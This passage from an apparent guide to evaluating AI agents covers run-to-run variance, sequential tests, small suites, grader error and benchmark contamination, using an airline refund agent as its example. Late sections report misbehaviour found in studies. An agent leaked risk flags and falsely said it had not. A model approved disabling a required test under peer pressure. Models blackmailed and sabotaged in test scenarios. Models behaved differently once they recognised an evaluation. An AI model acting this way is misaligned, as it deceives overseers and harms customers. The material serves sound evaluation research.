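Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by combining three models with two harnesses and two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next words. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a team tests a new version once and sees a three-point improvement, the difference could be due to chance.

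The differences often began very early. In one case, two runs of the same agent produced identical text for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one produced "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. The other searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

Both of those runs used a temperature of zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause differences between runs. Lowering the temperature can also change how well the agent performs, so a test at zero may not reflect the agent that customers use. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero.

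Miller gives a statistical reason not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. For example, a model's chance of answering true-or-false questions correctly might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, it would always get a question right if that chance was above one half, and otherwise always get it wrong. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The average over a sample of questions is then less precise than it could have been with enough runs at the normal temperature.

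Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for a typical agent in their experiment, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes through the 500-task benchmark with each version, or 4,500 attempts per version. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 passes. These numbers allow only for chance between runs on the same tasks, so a claim about other software issues would need a wider margin.

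Their results also suggest that repetition helps more for agents than it did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. For the DeepSWE-preview agent with the 34.4% average, scores from complete passes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, or half the total variance. Unlimited repetition could then narrow the margin of error for new tasks by about 29%, compared with 14% for the typical model in the single-reply experiment.

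Longer tasks can be less predictable still. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance-related redshift of galaxies from images. They ran each task five times in each of 432 configurations, which varied the model, the time limit, the information in the request, the handling of the agent's reasoning and the instructions to check its work. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished on some runs but not on others. This share was lowest (18%) on the task that was easiest to finish and highest (72%) on the hardest.

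Agents failed to finish when they ran out of time. The limits were only 5, 10 or 20 minutes, so longer ones might have made finishing more predictable. But scores also varied among completed runs. On the three tasks where a specialist model could help, 54% of the variance came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, even after the researchers excluded runs that did no better than a trivial answer.

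Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each. They treat the share of variance that comes from real differences between configurations, here 0.46, as the reliability of one run. The reliability of an average of n runs is

0.46n / (1 + 0.46(n − 1)),

which passes the conventional standard of 0.8 at five runs. The answer depends on how different the configurations are. On a set of astronomy questions, nearly all of the agents relied on the same weak specialist model and got similar scores, so telling them apart would have taken 54 runs. Five runs is also not a rule for finding failures, since five runs miss a 30% failure 17% of the time.

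Even on easy questions, a model that can answer correctly may not do so consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try. They averaged 86% when the score required consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

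The benchmark doesn't show how often models fail on easy questions, because it includes a family of prompts only if at least one of five models failed the original prompt at least once in four tries. Its tasks also involve a single reply and no tools. The design is still useful for a team that can do 16 runs to test how its agent handles refunds to strangers. Running one conversation 16 times would test consistency on that conversation alone, while running four versions of it four times each would also show whether a change of wording matters. With only four runs per version, the team would be more likely to miss a failure that only one version triggers. If that failure occurs in 30% of runs, four runs will miss it 24% of the time.

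### Three verdicts and stopping early

A tester who runs each scenario several times needs a rule for turning the results into a decision. Bhardwaj uses three verdicts. The tester sets a required pass rate and computes a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true pass rate. The verdict is *pass* if the whole interval is at or above the requirement, *fail* if the whole interval is below it, and *inconclusive* otherwise. With a requirement of 85%, an agent that passes 45 of 50 runs has an interval of 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. Passing 90 of 100 runs narrows the interval to 83% to 94%, which is still inconclusive. Passing 180 of 200 is just enough for a pass.

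An inconclusive result calls for more runs, but adding them until the whole interval meets the requirement would give a bad agent extra chances to pass. *Sequential testing* accounts for these repeated checks. In the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, testers check the evidence after every run and stop as soon as there is enough, using limits that control the overall risk of error.

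Suppose the airline wants a scenario to pass on at least 90% of runs and considers 80% unacceptable. It accepts a 5% risk of failing an agent that meets the 90% standard and a 10% risk of passing one at 80%. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- Each passed run lowers the score by ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118.
- Each failed run raises it by ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693.
- The scenario passes when the score reaches −2.25, which is ln(0.10/0.95).
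- The scenario fails when the score reaches 2.89, which is ln(0.90/0.05).

A failed run counts about six times as much as a passed one because it is much stronger evidence about which rate is true. A scenario passes after 20 passed runs in a row and fails after five failed runs in a row. If one run fails along the way, the scenario needs at least 26 runs to pass.

A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 100 to meet the same standards. Wald's approximations give these averages for the sequential version:

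| Agent's true pass rate | Average number of runs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 90% | 54 |
| 85% | 80 |
| 80% | 54 |

Bhardwaj gives 34 runs for the last case, but his formula gives 54. The test takes longest when the true rate lies between the two standards, and with bad luck it can take well over 100 runs. A team should therefore set a maximum number of runs and report the scenario as inconclusive if the test reaches it.

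In one of his experiments, Bhardwaj compared sequential testing with a fixed 100 runs and found that the sequential test needed only 22. But the agents passed every run, so the sequential test always stopped at about the earliest point it could. With an agent that passes 90% of the time, the airline would save about half the runs. Because no agent's pass rate fell, the experiment also doesn't show how often sequential testing would catch an agent that had got worse. It covered only three domains (online shopping, customer support and writing code), so its results help decide how many runs to do, but not which scenarios to include.

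Bhardwaj also compared *behavioural fingerprints*, which summarize a run by features such as the tools used, the number of steps and the length of the output. Fingerprints showed a change in 86% of comparisons, while pass rates showed none. A fingerprint can reveal that an agent has started working differently before it begins to fail, but the change may be harmless or even an improvement, so someone still has to look at the runs. Another of his methods analyses stored runs instead of new ones, and he reports a saving of 100%. He acknowledges that this can't establish whether a new version has got worse, since no stored runs of that version exist yet.

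False alarms accumulate across scenarios here too, as they do when a tester counts kills. If each of 50 scenarios has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 92%, and correcting for this takes more runs.

At Bhardwaj's price of $5 to $15 a run, running each of the 50 scenarios 22 times would cost $5,500 to $16,500 before any such correction, and running each 54 times would cost $13,500 to $40,500. His 100 runs per scenario would cost $25,000 to $75,000. A team with an agent as simple as those in his experiments may be able to afford 100 runs. A team with an expensive agent could use sequential tests for its refund and cancellation scenarios and run each routine look-up scenario once.

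## What small hand-picked suites have been shown to do

Most teams start with far fewer scenarios than these calculations call for. In January 2026, Anthropic recommended starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. In its experience, teams put off testing because they think they need hundreds of tasks, and tests get harder to write the longer a team waits. Teams can find failures in their bug tracker and support queue or, if they have no users yet, start with the checks they already do by hand before each release.

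The case for that range depends on early changes having large effects. Anthropic adds that a mature agent may need a larger and harder suite because improvements to it are smaller. For example, with 50 scenarios per version and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester would detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% only about 40% of the time.

A suite built from past failures can also be lopsided. If every complaint was about a refund the airline shouldn't have paid, an agent that refused all refunds would pass every test. Anthropic therefore advises including both situations where the agent should act and situations where it shouldn't.

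This advice rests on experience. Researchers have instead measured how many tasks a tester can drop from a large public benchmark without changing the result. A subset can at best reproduce the full benchmark's result, so these experiments don't show whether the benchmark had the right tasks.

### Reaching the same verdict with fewer tasks

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) examines whether a team can tell which of two agents is better without running every task. Huang used published results for pairs of agents that had both attempted nearly all the tasks, so the final verdict was known. Huang then revealed the results in hundreds of different orders and checked whether a tester who stopped early would have reached the same verdict.

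The tester in this replay follows a fixed rule. After seeing some of the tasks, the tester draws 200 random resamples from them, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed. If the first agent is ahead in at least 95% of the resamples, the tester declares it better. If it is level or behind in at least 95%, the tester declares that it isn't better. Otherwise, the tester gives no verdict. A given number of tasks is enough only if it meets three targets:

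- **Errors.** The tester reaches the wrong verdict in at most 5% of cases. This must hold both when the first agent is really better and when it isn't.
- **Coverage.** In at most 5% of cases does the tester give a verdict before seeing a roughly proportional share of each group of tasks. The groups are code repositories in SWE-bench, for example, and areas of customer service in tau-bench.
- **Unresolved comparisons.** The tester gives no verdict in at most 25% of cases. Without this target, a rule could keep its error rate low by deciding only the easy comparisons.

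Huang applied these targets to four sets of results. AppWorld tests agents that operate everyday apps through code, tau-bench simulates customer service, and SWE-bench Lite contains software issues like those in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the share of tasks that was enough, in steps of five percentage points:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | To confirm any lead | To confirm a lead above 5 points | To confirm a lead above 10 points |
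|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 153 | 15% (88 tasks) | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 6 | 25% (70 tasks) | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 78 | 90% (450 tasks) | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 276 | not enough at 95% | 55% | 35% |

The smallest of these numbers, 70 tasks, is still above Anthropic's range, and it comes from only four agents. But confirming any lead, however small, is hard because one task can determine which of two closely matched agents finishes ahead. A team that has just fixed a major fault is usually looking for a much bigger difference.

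The main problem was that the tester often gave no verdict. With a quarter of the tasks, both SWE-bench sets met the targets for errors and coverage, but the tester gave no verdict in 56% of comparisons on SWE-bench Lite and 94% on SWE-bench Verified. Reporting only the error rate would have made a quarter of the tasks look sufficient.

The decision rule is part of the reason 95% of SWE-bench Lite was not enough. It relies on resampling, which doesn't account for how few tasks remain. Suppose that after 285 of the 300 tasks, the first agent has solved 58 that the second failed, and the second has solved 42 that the first failed. The last 15 tasks can't overturn a lead of 16. Yet the first agent would be level or behind in about 6% of resamples, so the tester would still give no verdict. The coverage rule matters too. When Huang relaxed it by one task per repository, 75% of SWE-bench Lite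 was enough. On AppWorld, a less cautious decision rule reduced the share needed from 15% to 10%, and a more cautious one raised it to 25%.

Running the cheapest tasks first worked badly. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but it never included the required share of each area of customer service. When Huang forced a verdict at that point, the tester failed to recognise the better agent in four of the five comparisons with a lead above five points, including both with a lead above ten. An airline team could easily make the same mistake, since a look-up takes fewer steps than a refund that needs a supervisor's approval.

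### Putting agents in order

Comparing many agents is easier in one respect, because a ranking can be useful even if a few neighbouring agents are in the wrong order. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used published results from eight agent benchmarks. The study used some agents' results to choose a subset of tasks, then tested how well that subset ranked the other agents and predicted their scores on the full benchmark. The table gives averages over several ways of choosing tasks. The first column is Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings, and the second is R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. In both columns, 1 is perfect.

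| Agents left out when choosing the tasks | Ranking | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Agents released later | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| All agents using a particular harness | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.86 | 0.46 |

Predicted rankings stayed much more accurate than predicted scores. If a new harness makes every agent do ten points better on the chosen tasks than on the rest, all the predicted scores will be too high, but the agents will still be in the right order.

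Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. A task helps separate two agents only when one passes and the other fails. If a share p of agents pass a task, two agents picked at random will differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a task that half of agents pass, 42% for one that 30% or 70% pass, and 9.5% for one that 95% pass.

The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and gave more reliable rankings than the other methods. On the 50 airline tasks of TAU-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, it kept about 27 and reached an average correlation of 0.94. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.86, and the worst scored 0.71. Choosing only the hardest tasks did much worse, averaging 0.64 across the benchmarks, because agents that fail every task all get the same score.

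A team building one agent may find the filter hard to use because it needs pass rates from at least five to ten agents that have run the whole benchmark, and closer to 15 for stable results. One of the benchmarks had only four tasks in the 30–70% range, too few to rank agents. Ndzomga recommends rerunning the full benchmark after a sudden improvement in agents, which can make previously useful tasks too easy. He advises against using the method to measure an agent's absolute capability.

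The number of tasks a ranking needs also depends on the benchmark. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for small subsets of four benchmarks for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They chose tasks whose pattern of successes and failures across agents resembled that of the whole benchmark. To check a subset size, they left out each agent in turn, chose the tasks using the others, and compared the estimated results with those from the full benchmark. To avoid picking a size that had passed by luck, they kept the smallest one that reached a correlation of at least 0.95 along with the sizes just above and below it.

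| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 295 | 50 | 17% |
| CUA-World | 143 | 26 | 18% |
| MyPCBench | 184 | 38 | 21% |
| OSWorld2 | 63 | 52 | 83% |

The share of tasks kept varies widely, but the number only doubles, from 26 to 52. A rule like "keep a sixth of the tasks" would have worked for OSWorld but left about ten tasks for OSWorld2. The subsets of 26 and 52 tasks happen to be close in size to Anthropic's 20 to 50, but they don't support using that many scenarios for other purposes, because Aggarwal and colleagues chose the tasks to reproduce existing scores and rankings. They also warn that a subset may need rechecking as agents improve.

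Careful selection sometimes adds very little. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested how well agents work in a team, using 240 tasks in eight categories, such as refusing an unsafe shortcut and taking over a weaker model's work. For users who want a cheaper test, they selected five tasks from each category, 40 in all. These ranked 25 model configurations almost exactly as the full set did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.94. Ignoring ties, this means that (τ + 1)/2, or 97%, of the pairs of configurations were in the same order in both rankings.

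That figure is inflated, because the same 25 configurations helped to select the tasks. When Wu and colleagues selected tasks using half of the configurations and ranked the other half, τ was 0.89. Random subsets of 40 tasks, five from each category, reached 0.88, so almost any balanced subset of that size would have worked about as well. The configurations were also easy to rank, because their overall scores ranged from 19 to 82 out of 100. The selected tasks were less reliable for estimating individual scores, which differed from those on the full set by 2.5 points on average and by as much as 11.1 for one configuration.

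Even if random subsets do well on average, any one of them may be unrepresentative. *HoloCosm* (2026) points out that a team normally picks one subset and reuses it for every model it tests. If that subset is unrepresentative, it affects every later comparison. Repeating the random selection ten times on three benchmarks produced subsets of noticeably different quality. Balancing the groups and checking a new subset against old results from the full suite both reduce this risk.

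### Predicting the full score

To estimate the full-suite score itself, a team has to do more than choose tasks. The average over 50 random tasks has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so the full score could be 14 points higher or lower. Several methods try to reduce this error by using other models' results to learn how performance on a few tasks relates to performance on all of them.

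Small hand-picked suites can save a lot of work when the new model resembles the models used to pick the tests. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reported that 100 chosen questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, estimated a model's score as well as more than 400 random ones. In that comparison, the models used to build the method and those used to test it were drawn at random from the same pool.

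Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each. Each method predicted a new model's full score from its results on at most 50 items. When the new models resembled the old ones, one simple method beat most of the others. It chooses items at random and uses the old models' results to fit a formula that predicts the full score. This reduced the average error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 results. Keeping the best of 10,000 random subsets raised the reduction only to 42%, so most of the benefit came from the formula and very little from the choice of items.

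When the new models were better than all the old ones, most methods lost their advantage and did no better than the plain average of a random sample. Only one method, which uses the sample to correct the bias in its own predictions, consistently beat the plain average, and its gains were modest. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula using only models with less than 80% accuracy. It still worked for similar models, but its predictions were much worse for more accurate ones.

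This is a serious weakness for a team testing a new release, which it hopes will be better than any it has tested. Suppose the airline's earlier versions all struggled with refunds, and their results on ten refund scenarios closely tracked their overall pass rates. A new model that handles refunds well but misreads delegates' permissions would break that relationship, and the formula would predict too high a score. A plain random sample gives a less precise estimate, but its accuracy doesn't depend on the new version resembling the old ones.

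Researchers still disagree somewhat about the value of choosing items. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, selected questions that predict the full score without duplicating one another. Together with a better prediction formula, this gave smaller errors than existing methods, except when very few earlier results were available to learn from. A team with only a handful of past versions of its agent is likely to be in that position.

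### Scenarios that every agent passes

These experiments show that a few dozen tasks can often rank agents and can sometimes estimate a score. They say little about whether a few dozen scenarios will find an agent's faults or limit its failure rate in use. The clearest sign of the difference is a scenario that every version passes:

| Purpose | Scenarios it needs | Is a scenario that every version passes useful? |
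|---|---|---|
| Ranking agents | Ones that some agents pass and others fail | No, because it separates nobody |
| Estimating the full suite's score | Ones that together resemble the full suite | Yes, in proportion to how many the full suite has |
| Finding faults | Ones likely to provoke a failure | Yes, as an alarm in case a later version fails it |
| Bounding the failure rate in use | A random sample of real calls | Yes, because easy calls are part of real use |

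Wu and colleagues found 28 tasks that at least 95% of the configurations passed. Of these, 26 were about resisting unsafe pressure or reporting misconduct. Because the 28 tasks do little to help rank the models, Wu and colleagues consider them candidates for replacement in a later version, which makes sense for a leaderboard. Ndzomga's filter would also remove them.

The airline should keep such scenarios. A scenario in which every version so far has refused to refund a stranger doesn't help the airline choose between versions, but it may be the only one that fails if a developer accidentally deletes the identity check next month. Removing it would save a few runs and leave the suite unable to detect one of the most damaging mistakes the agent could make.

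A perfect record may also mean that a scenario is too mild. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the leading models passed at least 93% of the tests in which one teammate pushes for an unsafe shortcut. The researchers then made one of these situations harder by adding teammates who supported the request. When a single teammate asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required software test, it approved in 22% of runs. When four or more teammates backed the request, it approved in 43% to 48%. With fifteen neutral teammates, it approved in only 8%, so the pressure mattered more than the size of the team. A team whose agent always passes a safety scenario should therefore keep that scenario and add a harder version, such as one in which a stranger calls with a "colleague" who vouches for them.

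### Twelve scenarios about leaking data

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a small suite designed to find faults. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested whether agents reveal private information while doing ordinary office and customer-service work. Nobody in the scenarios tries to attack the agent, although one customer is pushy. Each institute wrote six scenarios and built its own test system. Each then ran all twelve scenarios ten times on each of three models, which the report calls A, B and C, for a total of 720 runs across both institutes.

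Each scenario had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria. Some covered whether the agent did the job correctly, and others whether it handled the data safely. This is the share of runs that met all of them:

| Model | Singapore's scenarios, run by Singapore | Singapore's scenarios, run by Korea | Korea's scenarios, run by Singapore | Korea's scenarios, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 15% | 21% | 20% |
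| B | 58% | 35% | 36% | 32% |
| C | 23% | 27% | 19% | 18% |

Most runs came close to meeting every criterion. Agents met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, but a single failure can mean that the agent leaked a password.

Ten runs were enough to expose the worst faults. In one scenario, a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. In all ten of Singapore's runs, models A and C met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety criterion. A suite that graded only correctness would have given both a perfect score. In a refund scenario, an agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags on the account. It then listed the flags in a message to the customer and reported that it hadn't revealed them.

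The institutes also had to account for agents that seemed safe because they had done so little, since an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. When an agent never reached the step a safety criterion covered, the graders marked that criterion as not applicable, and the institutes reported how often this happened. For model C on Korea's scenarios, graders marked 19% of the criteria as not applicable in Korea's runs but 2.5% in Singapore's. A safety score alone would not have shown how much of the risk Korea's runs left untested.

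Otherwise, the two systems gave similar results for most combinations of model and scenario set. The largest difference was on Singapore's scenarios, where model B met every criterion in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in Korea. If the systems were equivalent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time in any one comparison, and about 6% of the time in at least one of the six. The models' order also changed on Korea's scenarios, where model B met the largest share of correctness criteria when Singapore ran them and model A did when Korea ran them.

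The test systems differed in several ways that could explain this. In Korea's system, the agent had to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while in Singapore's, the agent and user took turns. The institutes also used different tool servers and different limits on the length of a run, and Singapore excluded 17 unfinished runs of Korea's scenarios from its results. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Ndzomga found that predicted scores become less reliable with an unfamiliar harness, and here the same scenarios produced different scores in two systems designed to match.

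Model B's safety results show the limits of a small suite most clearly. On Singapore's six scenarios, it met every applicable safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's 60. Someone who treated Singapore's 60 clean runs as a random sample of real requests would conclude that the model mishandles data less than 5% of the time. On Korea's six scenarios, it broke at least one safety criterion in 40% of the runs Singapore counted and 47% of the runs Korea counted. More runs of Singapore's scenarios would probably not have revealed these faults, which occurred in situations that those scenarios didn't include.

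## Why a passing suite can still mislead

Korea's six scenarios exposed leaks that Singapore's six had missed, so a few scenarios of a different kind were enough to reveal the problem in that experiment. Adding scenarios doesn't fix other errors. The grader may pass bad runs, or the developers may have tuned the agent to the suite. The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, or it may have changed since the team tested it. In each case, a thousand more scenarios of the same kind would narrow the margin of error, but the result would be just as misleading.

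### Grader error

Suppose the airline agent fails on 1% of calls, and the grader catches 80% of real failures but also flags 2% of good runs. In 10,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Grader flags the run | Grader passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good runs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The measured failure rate is 2.8% when the true rate is 1%, and only 29% of the flagged runs are real failures. Good runs outnumber bad ones by 99 to one, so even a low false-flag rate means most flags are wrong.

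A tester who knows both error rates can correct the result:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate).

The estimated true failure rate is then (2.78% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 1%. But this estimate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. With the same 278 flags, a false-flag rate of 1.5% would give a true failure rate of 1.6%, and a false-flag rate of 2.5% would give 0.4%. Reading every flagged run is safer, and a suite of 300 runs would produce only about eight.

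Reading the flags doesn't recover the failures that the grader passed. Normally, 299 runs without a failure support a claim of less than 1%. With this grader, they only limit the rate of failures it can catch, so the bound becomes 1% / 0.8, or 1.25%. Supporting the original claim would take 373 runs. (This grader would also flag about six good runs in 299, so a clean result here means that someone has read the flags and dismissed them all.)

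Reading a random sample of passed runs is a slow way to find missed failures. Only 20 of the 9,722 passed runs are bad, so a tester who read 60 would have a 12% chance of seeing a bad one. Giving the grader runs known to be bad is quicker, and mutants supply plenty of them. If the grader catches 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 56% to 94%. If the true rate were 56%, the 1.25% bound would rise to 1.8%.

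Detection rates also go out of date. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the rate at which language models detect errors in policy evaluation papers rose from about 30% to 99% in roughly eighteen months. Agent logs are a different kind of document, so these figures don't carry over, but a team that last measured its grader a year ago should measure it again.

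### Rules that the grader doesn't check

A grader can make no mistakes and still check too little. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that checks an agent's logs for broken rules. A language model extracts explicit rules from the agent's instructions and tool definitions, and model-based graders then compare each log with them. The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 runs of τ²-bench, which grades only outcomes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on 58 runs, but it broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%).

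Most of these violations were minor. The most common was writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which the instructions forbade. Others could matter more. In 11 cases the agent did the arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, which is harmless unless it makes a mistake. In another run, it cancelled the right two duplicate bookings but never looked them up again to confirm the cancellations had worked.

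AgentPex can make mistakes too. People checked 13 of the violations it flagged and all were real, but with so few checks, up to 21% of its flags could still be false. They checked only two cases it marked compliant, too few to show how often it misses a violation. AgentPex also can't replace the outcome check. At one tested cutoff, its main grader flagged only 48% of the runs that failed on outcome, because an error in the database often doesn't show in the conversation.

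At about two cents a run, a team can afford to check the agent with both ordinary code and a language model. For the airline, code can confirm from the log that an identity check came before each refund, and the language model can judge whether the agent followed rules about wording.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues used in several of the experiments on repeated runs and smaller suites, had better quality control than most teams can manage. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

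OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

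The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. Still, it amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The best models had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit, so faulty problems could account for most of the remaining failures.

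The automated tests were also too lenient in places. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the software projects in the benchmark reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In July, OpenAI audited that one too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

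A team can choose what to audit as OpenAI did, by picking the scenarios that the agent fails on nearly every run. These are a good place to look for faulty graders, and there are usually few enough to read in full. This audit finds only graders that are too strict, so the team still needs to test its graders on known bad runs to find the ones that are too lenient.

### Fitting the agent to the suite

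OpenAI also dropped SWE-bench Verified because models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter missing from its description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. Teams can largely avoid this problem by writing their scenarios privately, but they can't rule it out if they rely on published ones.

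Developers can fit an agent to a private suite without training a model. Suppose the airline's developers try 20 versions of the instructions on 50 scenarios, running each scenario once, and all 20 versions have the same 80% chance of passing each one. By luck alone, the best version will pass about 90%. If the developers keep that version and report its score, they will claim a ten-point improvement that doesn't exist. Adding an instruction for each failed scenario has a similar effect. A line such as "do not refund callers who say they are in hospital" fixes one scenario but doesn't cover other excuses.

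Teams usually guard against a misleading pass by holding out some scenarios, which the developers don't see while they work on the agent. If the team divided the scenarios at random and the agent passes 49 of 50 familiar ones but 41 of 50 held-out ones, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time, so the agent has probably been fitted to the familiar scenarios.

An experiment at Anthropic shows that a random split isn't always enough. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three fictional situations: blackmailing someone, sabotaging research and framing a person for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the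 ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to a low rate of misbehaviour on test situations that were not in its training data, which would usually count as success. But the model did not improve correspondingly on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of behaviour. They consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. They got the same low rate on the test, and better results on the audit, by training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas.

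The airline should therefore hold out whole kinds of scenario as well as a random share. It could keep back every scenario that involves a delegate, or ask someone who has never seen the suite to write a few dozen from the published policy. If the agent does well on familiar kinds and badly on these, the developers have taught it to pass the suite rather than to follow the policy.

Held-out scenarios become familiar, and so less useful, once developers have read the failures and fixed them. The team can then move them into the regression suite and write new ones for the next release, a practice called rotation. One held-out set may be harder than another, so to compare releases, the team should run both the old and new versions of the agent on the new set.

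### Agents that recognise a test

Adequacy criteria for ordinary software depend on the program behaving the same way in a test as in use. This is true of a sorting function, but a language model can behave differently when it sees signs of a test, such as a passenger called Test User or a database with only three bookings.

Recent models often notice when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on the institute's tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

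That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. A model can consider the possibility without believing it, and it might ask itself the same question during real work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more direct measure from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made. But cheema points out that Anthropic doesn't report how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

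Experiments have found effects in both directions, and sometimes none:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that invites cheating, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated on 7% of runs instead of 34%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment.
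- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents respond to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse.
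- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

The OpenAI result suggests that what an agent thinks a test is for can matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. An airline agent that thinks the insistent-stranger scenario tests helpfulness might pay a refund that it would refuse a real caller. If it correctly guesses that the test is about fraud, it might be more careful than usual. A team can't correct its pass rate without knowing which guess the agent made, and repeating the scenario won't help. If peralice's figures held for the airline's agent, ten thousand runs with that line included would give a very precise estimate of 7%, when the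 rate without it is 34%.

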